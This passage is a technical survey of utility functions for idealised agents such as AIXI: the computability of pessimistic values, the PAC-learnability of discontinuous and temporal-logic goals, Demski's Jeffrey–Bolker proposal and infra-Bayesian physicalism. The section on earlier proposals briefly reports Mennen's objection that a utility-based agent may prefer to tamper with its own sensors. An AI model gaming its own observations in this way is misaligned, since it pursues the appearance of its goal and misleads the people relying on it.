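The Choquet integral also has an advantage in computability. By Theorem 16, if a utility function over infinite histories is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and the hypothesis is lower semicomputable, then the value of the best policy is lower semicomputable. The same holds for the value of any fixed policy if the policy and hypothesis together give lower-semicomputable probabilities.

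The proof relies on finding beginnings that guarantee a certain utility. Suppose every continuation of a beginning x has utility above some number q. A program can detect this by computing its rising estimates of the utility along all the continuations at once, because by Kőnig's lemma all the estimates exceed q at some finite length. The program can therefore list the beginnings that guarantee more than q and add up its rising estimates of their probabilities, without double-counting a beginning and its continuations. Repeating this for more and more values of q gives an estimate of the Choquet integral that never falls. Only finitely many policies differ within the first n steps, so the program can approximate the value of the best policy by doing the same for all policies and keeping the highest estimate so far.

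This calculation doesn't use continuity, which is needed only so that some policy attains the maximum. For the button goal, for instance, the Choquet integral of a policy is the probability that the agent presses the button before the history ends, and a program can approximate this probability from below too. We can also assume without loss of generality that a continuous utility function is non-negative. It is bounded here, so we can add a constant to make it non-negative, which raises every policy's Choquet integral by the same amount.

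On the death reading, by contrast, lower semicomputability can fail even if the utilities of all histories are computable. The probability P(x) that the history ends after x is ν(x) minus the total probability of x's continuations. A program can estimate both terms only from below, so its estimate of the difference may rise or fall.

Suppose only the next reward counts, it is either 0 or −1, and a program has so far found probability 0.3 for 0 and 0.2 for −1. If the remaining half counts as death, the estimated value is −0.2. Finding another 0.1 for −1 lowers the estimate to −0.3. Further discoveries can lower it but never raise it, so the program approaches the value from above. If the remaining half counts as the worst case, the first estimate is −0.7. Finding another 0.1 for −1 leaves it unchanged, and finding another 0.1 for 0 raises it to −0.6. No discovery can lower this estimate, because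 it already assigns −1 to all the probability the program has not yet found. The most general utility functions on the enlarged space therefore have no equivalent Choquet integral. One example is the sum of negative rewards up to the agent's death, which is higher than the sum along the worst continuation.

A more computable value does not necessarily lead to a better approximation of AIXI. A program has to compare the values of two actions to choose between them, and if it has only the lower bounds 0.6 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the second may still turn out to be worth 0.9. Estimates that only rise toward the true value therefore do not improve on the limit-computable, near-optimal policy of Leike and Hutter, whose argument requires only that the values be limit computable.

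Lower semicomputability still helps, because every estimate is a lower bound on the value. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this can be used to prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, converges if its proof system is strong enough. Once the agent has seen part of its history, Bayes' rule brings back the division that can make estimates of the recursive value fall. Wyeth and Hutter avoid this division by having the agent maximise the integral over only those histories that begin with what it has seen. The divisor is the same for every policy, so leaving it out does not change which policy is best.

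### Is there a reason to be pessimistic?

Interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not imply that an agent should assume the worst. Wyeth and Hutter admit this in their conclusion, and suggest that a philosophically justified normalisation might be a better response. In the earlier post, Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism but offers a technical one. If the beginning of a history has a short description and the worst percepts that can follow it are computable, then a short program can behave as expected up to that point and output those percepts afterwards. The universal mixture gives short programs a large weight, so it already gives the worst continuation substantial weight. But the same argument applies to the best continuation. As Wyeth recognises, this points towards a Hurwicz rule, which weighs the best case against the worst.

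A commenter on the post defends pessimism differently, arguing that an agent cannot steer events it knows nothing about, so these will turn out about average. An average outcome is much worse than one a capable agent has optimised. This argument supports expecting less from the unknown, but not expecting the worst.

Computability does not settle the choice between pessimism and optimism either. An optimist gives each ended history the utility of its best continuation, so its value for a policy is minus the pessimist's value for the opposite utility function −u. By Theorem 16, if u is computable, a program can approximate the optimist's value from above, just as it can approximate the pessimist's from below. The two attitudes are therefore equally computable, but they lead to very different behaviour, since an optimist is drawn to any action after which its predictions run out. In the perilous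 environment, it assigns a value of 2 to always taking action 2, which is the most that any policy could earn.

In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says that this early conference paper lacks complete proofs and that its support for pessimism needs further study.

### Earlier proposals and later work

*Universal agents and utility functions* replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility for each possible future history. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that such an agent may still prefer to tamper with its own sensors, because its utility depends on what it observes. In his version, utility depends on the agent's actions and the program the world is running, whether or not the agent can observe the result. For infinite lifetimes, he proves that a best policy exists if, for each program, similar sequences of actions have similar utilities.

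Wyeth and Hutter say that their framework subsumes these proposals, but converting Mennen's utilities into a utility function over histories may produce one that is not continuous. The conversion gives each infinite history the average utility of the programs that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. Suppose one program always outputs the same percept, and Mennen's agent assigns utility 1 to a world that runs on that program and 0 to every other world. A history in which the percept repeats forever then has positive utility, because this program might have produced it. A history that departs from the pattern, even after a billion steps, has utility 0, because it rules the program out. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem does not cover this agent, although Mennen's does.

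They also cite Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which prefer histories to which they assigned low probability. If the utility function is a discounted sum in which each step contributes minus the probability of the history so far, it is continuous, so a best policy exists. But a program can approximate the universal mixture only from below, and hence this utility only from above, so Theorem 16 does not apply.

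Functions of this kind belong to the larger class that Wyeth and Hutter planned to study next. In June 2026, Wyeth announced a paper with Hutter, *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, which classifies functions of real numbers by how far they are from being computable. He explains that calculating an agent's value combines an uncomputable mixture with operations on real numbers, such as sums and products, and that the classification helps show how uncomputable the result is. The paper lays groundwork for studying AIXI but does not deal with utility functions. Judging by their titles, none of Wyeth's posts up to mid-August 2026 presents the planned extension.

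## Can an agent learn to pursue a discontinuous goal?

AIXI starts with a prior over all the environments it considers possible, but much of reinforcement learning theory does not use a prior. There, the agent tries actions, records what happens and then settles on a policy, and theorists ask how many trials it needs. If the utility function is continuous, a number of trials fixed in advance is enough. For the button goal, no such number exists unless the agent already knows something about its environment.

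### What it means to learn a goal

In this theory the environment is usually a Markov decision process with finitely many states, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's latest action. The agent sees the current state and knows which states and actions exist, but not the probabilities. It can return to the starting state at any time, so a trap ruins only one trial, whereas AIXI has a single history and cannot leave a trap. After N steps the agent must commit to a policy.

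Yang and colleagues call a utility function PAC-learnable, short for "probably approximately correct", if some learning method meets the following standard in every environment. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the method outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected utility is within ε of the best attainable. The number of steps N may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. It cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent would have to know them to work out when to stop.

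### How continuity makes learning possible

Yang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that every continuous utility function is PAC-learnable. They turn it into a task with a fixed number of steps:

1. Choose a horizon H long enough for the finite table described in the first section to be accurate to within ε/3.
2. Treat every history of up to H steps as a separate state of a new environment, in which the agent gets no reward before step H and the table entry at step H.
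3. Run an existing PAC method for tasks of fixed length. They use one that Christoph Dann and colleagues published in 2019.

Yang and colleagues use ε/2 instead of ε/3, which is slightly too loose because three errors can add up. The table can undervalue the best policy by its full error and overvalue the learned policy by the same amount, and the learning method adds its own error.

The number of trials is finite but can be enormous. With two states, two actions and a horizon of H = 66 steps, the new environment has 4^66, or about 5 × 10^39, full-length histories. A learner needs far fewer trials if it uses the fact that the original environment has only four combinations of state and action, and estimates the next-state probabilities for each. If these estimates are wrong by at most 0.0001 for any set of next states, the estimated probability of any event in the first 66 steps is wrong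 by at most 66 × 0.0001 = 0.0066. Continuity matters here because it means the errors add up over only H steps.

If the utility function is also computable, a program can find H and fill in the table. Theorem 5 states that some program then learns a near-optimal policy within a bounded number of computing steps.

Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. In Yang and colleagues' counterexample, each step of a history is labeled a or b, and every history has utility 1 except abaabaaab…, in which each run of a is one longer than the last. That history has utility 0, and the function is discontinuous there. Yang and colleagues argue that every policy has expected utility 1 because a process with finitely many states has probability 0 of producing this sequence. This overlooks policies that remember the whole history, which can produce the sequence and get utility 0 if the agent's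 actions determine the letters. The example still shows that continuity is unnecessary, because any policy that looks only at the current state has expected utility 1, and the agent can pick one without any trials.

### Goals in temporal logic

Many researchers state an agent's task in linear temporal logic, a language devised for specifying programs. It combines statements about the current state with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express, for instance, that a car stuck in a valley should eventually reach the top, or that a pendulum should eventually stay upright for ever. Such formulas are attractive because it is hard to write a reward function that captures the behaviour one wants.

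In an earlier paper, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that a temporal-logic goal is PAC-learnable if and only if there is some H such that the first H steps always decide whether the agent achieves it. For a goal with utility 0 or 1, this condition is equivalent to continuity. "Press by day 30" is therefore learnable, while "press on some day", "never press" and "press infinitely often" are not.

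The proof uses two similar environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and wants to eventually reach a state h. In the first environment, action 1 leads to h with probability p, and action 2 leads with probability p to a trap from which the agent can never reach h. Otherwise the agent stays at g. In the second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that always takes the right action reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, and an agent that always takes the wrong one never reaches h.

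Suppose the agent tries N times and never leaves g. It then has no evidence about which environment it is in. Whatever policy it settles on, its chances of success in the two environments add up to 1, because it will eventually leave g, and the action it takes at that moment succeeds in exactly one of them. The policy therefore cannot be near-optimal in both. So in at least one environment, an agent that has never left g fails at least half the time. Since the chance of never leaving g is at least (1 − p)^N, the agent can keep its failure probability down to δ only if

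N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is 230 tries if p is 0.01, 2,302 if p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Both environments have three states and two actions whatever p is, so any number of tries that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions is too small for some p.

Discounting removes the difficulty because it makes the hard cases almost worthless. If reaching h on step t is worth 0.9^(t−1), always taking the right action has expected value p/(0.1 + 0.9p), which is below 0.01 whenever p is 0.001 or less. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 can take either action in those cases, so it never has to look for transitions rarer than one in a thousand.

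The same pair of environments works for every other temporal-logic goal without a deadline if we change what the states stand for. For "press infinitely often", suppose the agent presses at every step in g and h and never in the trap. It achieves the goal if it ends up in h and fails if it ends up in the trap. Yang and colleagues show that each such goal has a loop that the agent can repeat any number of times without settling the outcome. The excluded sequence abaabaaab… is not a counterexample to their theorem, because no temporal-logic formula is true of that sequence alone.

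They also ran existing learning algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose steeply as p fell. The theorem does not imply that learning fails in any particular environment. For any fixed p, the agent can find the right action with enough tries, but it cannot tell in advance how many it needs.

### Discounted stand-ins

Researchers trained agents on temporal goals for years before this result, usually by substituting a discounted utility function. Yang and colleagues trace the approach to Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, who turned formulas into rewards in 2014. In 2019 Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues found cases where that translation went wrong, and they and others proposed corrected versions.

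A scheme that Alper Bozkurt and colleagues published in 2020 replaces a discontinuous goal with discounted rewards. A finite automaton reads the history, and the agent achieves its goal if the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often. Each visit to an accepting state earns a reward of 1 − γ₁ and multiplies all later rewards by γ₁. Every other state earns nothing and multiplies later rewards by γ₂. For the goal of reaching h, the automaton enters an accepting state when the agent arrives and stays there. The rewards from then on add up to 1, so arriving after k steps is worth γ₂^k in total, which is a discounted version of the original goal.

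Yang and colleagues prove that this utility function is computable, and therefore learnable, for any fixed γ₁ and γ₂ below 1. As the two parameters approach 1 in a suitable way, the best policy for this stand-in becomes the best policy for the original goal. In each environment, some values below 1 are already close enough for this to hold, but those values depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

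If the discount factor γ₂ is too low, the agent can learn a policy that maximises discounted reward but not its chance of reaching h. Suppose a slow route reaches h for certain after 100 steps, and a shortcut reaches it at once with probability 1/2 but otherwise leaves the agent stuck for ever. With γ₂ = 0.99 the slow route is worth 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the agent takes the shortcut and fails half the time. With γ₂ = 0.999 the slow route is worth about 0.90 and the agent takes it, but if that route takes 1,000 steps, its value drops to 0.37 again. For any fixed discount factor below 1, the agent will prefer the shortcut if the slow route is long enough. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved more generally in 2022 that no translation of "reach the target" into discounted rewards preserves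 optimal policies, or even near-optimal ones, in all environments.

In 2017, Michael Littman and colleagues proposed a different substitute, in which each "always" or "eventually" has a fixed probability of expiring at each step. "Eventually reach h" then means "reach h before a random deadline". Yang and colleagues prove that these goals are learnable too, but their bound on the horizon grows quickly when a formula combines several operators. If each operator expires with probability 0.01 per step, the bound for an error of 0.01 is 459 steps with one operator and about 46,000 with two.

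### Learning with extra information

The impossibility proof needs p to be arbitrarily small. An agent that knows a lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities can rule out environments where p is smaller. For example, if it knows that every possible transition has probability at least 0.001, and it takes an action at g 2,995 times without leaving, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the action never leads anywhere else. A 2019 algorithm by Pranav Ashok and colleagues uses such a limit to learn near-optimal policies for reaching a target. If the assumption is false and the true p is one in a billion, the agent will almost certainly dismiss the action that could have taken it to h.

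Another approach limits how long success takes. In 2024, Jakub Svoboda and colleagues introduced the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps D that the best policy takes to reach the target when it succeeds. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of those successes take longer than D/ε steps. The agent can therefore aim to reach the target by a deadline of D/ε steps and lose at most ε in success probability. For D = 50 and ε = 0.01, the deadline is 5,000 steps. In the two look-alike environments D is 1/p, so a known limit on D again excludes very small values of p.

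*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends this measure to games in which an attacker tries to reach a target and a defender tries to prevent it. Given an upper bound on the measure, the number of samples needed is polynomial in that bound, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. Each player runs its own algorithm and sees only the states in which it moves, but the players must cooperate while they learn. Otherwise, a defender with a move that leads straight to the target could make it in every practice game, and the attacker would never see the rest of the environment.

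These two assumptions help with reaching a target. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm for all temporal-logic goals, and somewhat more, when the agent knows the environment's ε-recurrence time, which is roughly how long a finite run must be to show, with high probability, what the agent will keep doing forever. The number of samples is again polynomial. All three kinds of information supply a horizon that the goal itself lacks, but Palasamudram and colleagues point out that agents typically don't have this information in practice.

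### Optimal policies without a date

An agent with no extra information can still learn a discontinuous goal if it does not need to know when it has finished. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves this for all temporal-logic goals by translating them into long-run average reward.

The rewards must depend on the past. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, and at each step it can either wait at home or drive to the station and back. If the reward depends only on the current move, visiting once and then waiting for ever has the same long-run average reward as never visiting, even though only the first achieves the goal. The translation therefore uses a reward machine that records every transition the agent has seen. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent stays in a loop that, based on the transitions seen so far, would achieve the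 goal if repeated for ever, and 0 otherwise. If the agent later discovers a transition that breaks the loop, the machine updates which loops it rewards.

This method requires no knowledge of the probabilities, and a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best chance of achieving the goal. However, it needs a machine whose size grows exponentially, and it assumes finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. It also doesn't avoid the impossibility result, because long-run average reward is discontinuous and not PAC-learnable.

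To maximise average reward, the agent solves a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The discount factor eventually passes the critical value, which a fixed discount factor might not reach, and from some round on every policy the agent computes is optimal. The proof needs deterministic policies, because a policy that chooses a bad action with probability 1/k² in round k can stay within every tolerance without ever being exactly optimal.

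Palasamudram and colleagues reach the same kind of guarantee without converting the goal into rewards. They treat only the goal of reaching a target, but other temporal goals reduce to it. The agent first finds the states from which it can achieve the goal with certainty, then maximises its chance of reaching one of them. These states depend only on which transitions are possible. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 2^−k. If this is correct, the policy it learns is within 2^−k of optimal, except with probability at most 2^−k. The assumption is eventually correct, and the tolerance eventually falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best. This gap is positive because only finitely many policies choose a fixed action in each state, and one of them is optimal. After that, each stage fails with probability at most 2^−k, so with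 probability 1 the algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes.

They describe this as stronger than the 2024 result, which they say shows only that the policies' values converge to the best one, but that paper also claims exact optimality from some round on. Their other criticism is fairer. The 2024 proof does not show how the time at which optimality arrives depends on the environment's properties. Their own threshold depends on the smallest transition probability and the gap between policies. The agent knows neither, so it cannot tell when it has passed the threshold, just as nobody can tell when the guesses of a limit-computable function have settled. If it could tell, the goal would be PAC-learnable.

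The theoretical waiting time can be very long. In the look-alike environments with p equal to one in a billion, the guess becomes correct at stage 30. At that stage, an agent that explores at random a tenth of the time has, by the paper's cautious estimate, a chance of about 10^−31 of meeting the rarest transition in one run, which implies at least 10^31 runs.

With some adjustments, the algorithm did far better in practice. On nine standard test problems, the learned policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case. In one problem the highest possible chance of reaching the target was 0, so every policy was optimal. In another, a model of processes that compete for shared resources, the policies were optimal at stage 2, but the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the chance of success began to converge only around stage 16. An agent that used those bounds to decide when to stop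 practising would have continued long after it had found the best policy.

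## Can utility be assigned to propositions instead of complete histories?

The utility functions discussed so far assign a number to every complete history, although no agent ever sees a complete history. An agent could instead assign numbers to propositions such as "I will press the button on some day", which it can consider today without reading a whole history. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* recommends this change, with the button goal as its main example.

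### The view that Demski rejects

Demski calls his target "reductive utility". It has three tenets:

- An agent's beliefs are about possible worlds, each of which is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
- Its preferences are a function from these worlds to real numbers.
- That function is computable.

He admits that he may be attacking a straw man, since he has heard this view in conversation but doesn't recall a written defence of it. Suppose that the universe is made of quarks and an agent cares about beauty. Under the first two tenets, its utility function must detect beauty from facts about quarks. Under the third, a program must be able to approximate the utility after reading finitely many of those facts. The third tenet excludes the button goal whether utility is assigned to physical worlds or to histories of actions and percepts, which are much less detailed.

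### Utilities for propositions

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* appeared in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, their theory starts with a Boolean algebra of propositions that the agent can meaningfully entertain. This means that the agent can combine any of them using "and", "or" and "not". Every proposition to which the agent gives a positive probability has a utility, which Jeffrey calls its desirability and which measures how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

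U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The utility of "A or B" is therefore a weighted average of the two utilities, and the weights are the probabilities.

This formula does not mention complete worlds. In Jeffrey's theory, a world would be a proposition that answers every question, and there may be no such proposition. Bolker's axioms even rule worlds out, because they require that any possible proposition can be made more specific. For example, "the agent never presses" splits into "the agent never presses and it rains on day 3" and "the agent never presses and it doesn't rain on day 3". Demski compares this approach to pointless topology, which starts from open regions instead of points. Jessica Taylor related pointless topology to ordinary point-set topology in a May 2020 post.

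The main rival to Jeffrey's theory is Leonard Savage's, which separates states of the world from acts and counts every way of assigning outcomes to states as an act. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that an agent must then rank acts she considers impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss. In Jeffrey's theory, acts are propositions, and the agent compares only propositions she thinks could be true.

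### Updating the value of the button

Demski's agent gets 10 for pressing the button on any day and −10 for never pressing it. It starts with probability 2^−(t+1) of first pressing on day t and probability 1/2 of never pressing. Suppose day 1 passes without a press. Two possibilities remain: a later press, with probability 1/4 and utility 10, and no press at all, with probability 1/2 and utility −10. The averaging formula gives

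(1/4 × 10 − 1/2 × 10) / (3/4) = −3.33.

After n days of waiting, the probability of a later press is 1/(2^n + 1), and the expected utility is 10 − 20/(1 + 2^−n).

| Days without a press | Probability of a later press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

A program can compute every entry, although no program can compute the utility function on complete histories. Demski notes that this agent would press at once, since pressing is worth 10 on any day.

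But an agent that is about to press should not think it has only a 1/4 chance of pressing on day 1. The value of −3.33 for waiting also depends on the agent treating its later choices as events to predict. After one day of waiting, it thinks it will probably never press. If it regarded tomorrow's press as its own decision, it could value waiting at 10. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should assign probabilities to its own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that Isaac Levi thinks such probabilities have no sensible interpretation, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz consider them meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

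The agent's preferences also do not determine its probabilities. Suppose we multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 + U/20, where U is its utility, and divide its utility by the same factor. The probability of a press on some day rises from 1/2 to 3/4, its utility falls from 10 to 6.67, and the utility of never pressing falls from −10 to −20. The averaging formula still holds, and the ranking of propositions does not change. An observer who knew all the agent's preferences could not tell whether it thought a press had probability 1/2 or 3/4. This ambiguity disappears only if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound.

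### Three points in one

Demski later said that he had combined three separate points into a false dichotomy. The first two are that beliefs can apply directly to events, without worlds, and that utilities can too. The third is that an uncomputable function on worlds seems strange as the basis of an agent's preferences, but less strange if it only summarises coherent estimates for events.

The third point does not depend on the other two. Demski acknowledges that one could keep the worlds and require only that the agent's estimates are computable. The calculations for the button would be the same.

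Giving up worlds also makes less difference than it seems, at least for propositions about finite beginnings of histories. If an agent's estimates for these propositions are bounded and obey the averaging formula, a standard theorem implies that they converge with probability 1 as the history unfolds. The limits define a utility function on complete histories whose expected values are the original estimates. In the button example, the estimates converge to −10 if the agent waits forever and stay at 10 after any press, which is the utility function we started with.

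If a program can compute the estimates, their limit is limit computable by definition. So an agent with computable estimates of this kind has a utility function that is limit computable on almost all histories, though not necessarily computable. This extends the third tenet to a limited degree.

### When the probability of a press is uncomputable

In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy asks how often the estimates are computable when the utility function is not. Her example changes only the agent's beliefs. A machine picks a random program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, runs it, and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. No program is the beginning of another, so each program of k bits has probability 2^−k.

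A program can compute the probability of any finite beginning of this history. In n steps the machine reads at most n bits, so the program only has to try every string of n coin tosses. But the probability that a press ever occurs is the probability that a random program halts, which is called Chaitin's constant, or Ω, and no program can compute it.

A program that could compute the first k binary digits of Ω could then run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that halt, until the total reached the number given by those digits. If another program of at most k bits halted after that, it would add at least 2^−k, and the total would exceed Ω. So any program of at most k bits that had not yet halted would never halt, and the k digits would solve the halting problem for all programs of that length or shorter.

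We can still approximate Ω from below by running more programs for longer. If the programs that have halted so far have a total probability of 0.4, then the expected utility at the start, 20Ω − 10, is at least −2, and this bound can only rise as more programs halt.

Whether this matters depends on the agent's options. If it can press the button itself for a certain 10, it should, because Ω is less than 1. But if it can either take a certain utility of 4 or leave everything to the machine, the machine is better if Ω is above 0.7. The rising estimates will eventually show that Ω is above 0.7 if it is, but if it is not, the agent may never find out.

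Kosoy's example shows that an agent may be unable to compute its expected utility even if it can compute the probability of every finite beginning of a history. This does not refute Demski, who claims only that coherent updating can be easy for some uncomputable utility functions and says that it can become extremely difficult if the prior is complicated.

### A press that comes on no particular day

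In the discussion of his post, Demski traces the difficulty to a rule of ordinary probability theory called countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability of a press on some day must equal the infinite sum of the probabilities of a first press on day 1, day 2 and so on. An agent can't enforce the rule by adjusting finitely many of its beliefs, and Demski points out that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory does not need it. (Bolker's own theorem does include a continuity condition on endless sequences of propositions. It leaves room for Demski's reply only if the agent does not define "a press on some day" as the limit of "a press by day n".)

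Without the rule, the agent in Kosoy's example can give "a press on some day" any probability from Ω to 1. If it chooses 1, this never contradicts its beliefs about particular days, however long it waits. Its expected utility is then 10 every day, which is trivial to compute. But if the random program never halts, which has probability 1 − Ω according to the agent's own beliefs about finite beginnings, the agent keeps expecting a press that never happens. It makes the same estimates as an agent that assigns utility 10 to waiting forever, so in practice it has given up the button goal.

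The extra probability belongs to a history that does not exist. As in the procrastination paradox, the propositions "a press will come", "it will not come on day 1", "it will not come on day 2" and so on cannot all be true, but any finite number of them can be true together. A theory without worlds allows the whole collection unless the agent adds a rule to exclude it. An agent that gives this history probability 0 has to compute Ω, while one that gives it a positive probability partly believes that a press will come on no particular day.

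Describing histories differently can make the button goal computable, but it can also allow descriptions that match no history. One commenter on the post suggested that the agent needs only two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed", since any function of two outcomes is computable. Demski replied that the agent observes one day at a time, and two outcomes are not enough to represent what it sees. He then considered starting each history with an extra entry, 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 if not, so that a program could read the utility from that entry. But a 1 followed by endless 0s describes no history, because the first entry means the button is pressed and the rest mean it never is.

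Demski challenged readers to find a way of describing histories that makes the goal computable, covers every history and leaves no invalid descriptions. We can easily meet the literal challenge by letting the invalid description stand for the history with a single press, on day 1. But then a program can't always determine from a description whether the agent pressed on day 1. A 1 followed by a thousand 0s might mean a press on day 1 or a first press after more than a thousand days.

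No other scheme avoids this problem. Suppose that every history is described by an infinite string of 0s and 1s, that every such string describes a history, and that programs can compute both the utility and each day's events from the string. For each t, take a description of a history whose first press is on day t. Some subsequence of these descriptions converges to a single description. By continuity, this limit has the utility of a press but no press on any day, which is impossible. The agent must therefore admit phantom histories, be unable to compute each day's events from the descriptions, or accept that the goal is uncomputable.

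### Beliefs set by a market

Demski prefers a version of his proposal based on logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "program 17 halts", before anyone has proved or refuted them. We can think of it as a market in which a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the statement's current probability. The traders are efficient programs that look for mistakes in the prices. The method sets the prices each day so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If an efficient program can find a pattern in the truth of these statements, the prices eventually reflect it.

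In Demski's version, the agent's expected utilities are also prices. The agent may revise them in any way that does not make it too easy to exploit through a series of bets. He suggests that shares in utility could pay out gradually as rewards arrive, or never pay out at all. Shares that never paid out would have a purely subjective price, like that of a collector's item, but trading would still push prices towards consistency with each other. The agent would then have no utility function, not even an implicit one it was trying to compute.

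With the original button goal, this agent presses as soon as it has any doubt that it will press later. But Demski concedes that if delay brings a real benefit, the agent "could totally procrastinate forever". Logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about statements that no computation settles, such as whether a program ever halts or whether the agent ever presses the button, so a trader who bets that the agent won't press later may never be paid. Demski compares the agent's belief that it will press later to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which is false of the ordinary numbers but logically consistent.

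He doesn't work out an example, and the size of the benefit matters. Logical induction does guarantee that the probability of any statement its axioms don't prove tends to a limit below 1. So if the agent never presses and its axioms are sound, it keeps some doubt d that it will press later. With Wyeth and Hutter's button, where a first press on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing is worth 0, waiting is eventually worth no more than about 1 − d. So an agent that values an immediate press correctly can't wait much beyond day 1/d once its doubt has settled. If d is 0.001, this is day 1,000.

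Now suppose that the value of pressing doubles with each day of delay, and never pressing is still worth 0. Waiting is then better whenever the agent is more than half sure that it will press later. Logical induction does not prevent the agent from being that sure every day forever. The gains from delay need not shrink if the utility function is unbounded, but they must shrink towards zero if it is bounded, so even a small lasting doubt will eventually outweigh them.

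### Perceptions or programs?

Demski's first tenet raises a different question, about what utilities should describe. In online discussions, some people argue that utilities can describe only perceptions. They reason that an agent knows the outside world through its senses and its own internal state through something like internal sensors. It therefore has only sense data, and its utility function can take nothing else as input.

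This argument is mistaken because an agent can care about things it cannot use as evidence. A parent who makes a will cares about events she will never perceive, and she can act on that concern because she has beliefs about how the will affects them. Demski also starts from the agent's experience, but he lets utilities apply to anything the agent infers from it, including tables, chairs and quarks. Restricting utilities to perceptions would not make them computable either. If the agent sees each day whether it has pressed the button, the button goal is a function of its perceptions, but it is still discontinuous.

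Kosoy agrees with Demski that utilities over physical configurations are a problem, because an agent would have to redefine its values whenever its understanding of physics changed. But she thinks Jeffrey's theory only hints at a solution. A full solution would specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change their utilities, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She also denies that the problem requires giving up utility functions. Her alternative is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she developed with Alexander Appel.

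"Infra-Bayesian" means the agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it judges each policy by the worst case in the set. Wyeth and Hutter's agent treats missing probability in a similar way. "Physicalism" means the agent regards itself as part of the universe, without a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Each of its hypotheses covers the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs, including programs the agent has not run.

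The agent's values apply to the programs that the universe runs, whatever the universe is made of. A selfish agent cares about runs of its own program on particular histories. An agent that wants diamonds cares about simulations of the physics that defines a diamond. If physicists replace their theory of matter, the agent's values stay the same, and it only has to work out which programs the universe runs according to the new theory.

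It does this with a calculation called the bridge transform. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. Whatever the output, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.1. These add up to 0.3, the part of the lamp's behaviour that need not depend on the program. The other 0.7 does depend on it, so the bridge transform gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the universe runs the program.

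The result is only a lower bound, because the universe might also run the program in some detail that the hypothesis leaves out, such as the motion of the atoms in the lamp. The agent can therefore have evidence that the universe runs a program, but never that it does not.

Together with worst-case reasoning, this makes the agent act as if running more programs could never make things worse, whatever values it starts with. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. Suppose the agent thinks it bad for the universe to run a certain program. It can't rule out that the universe already runs it, so it assumes the worst and judges every situation as if it did. It therefore sees no benefit in preventing the program from running in any particular place.

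Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither must be the worst outcome and having both the best. More generally, death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and creating another copy of it can never be bad. Under the rule that Kosoy and Appel propose for selfish agents, only the best-off copy counts. If one copy has a loss of 0.8 and another a loss of 0.3, the agent's loss is 0.3. For an unselfish agent, the destruction of everything that matters is the worst outcome, and no additional world can have negative value.

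Many people would disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer several possible explanations. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, because evolution never required them to be. The theory may contain a mistake. Agents may always give some probability to an afterlife, so they don't expect death to be the worst outcome. Or we may have to accept the principle. They find the first explanation most plausible and the last least plausible. A year later, Kosoy still regarded the conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew required accepting a strange philosophical claim.

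Lower-semicomputable utility functions have a similar limitation. In both cases, the agent can confirm that something happens but not that it never happens, and its utility function can assign higher utility only to what it can confirm.

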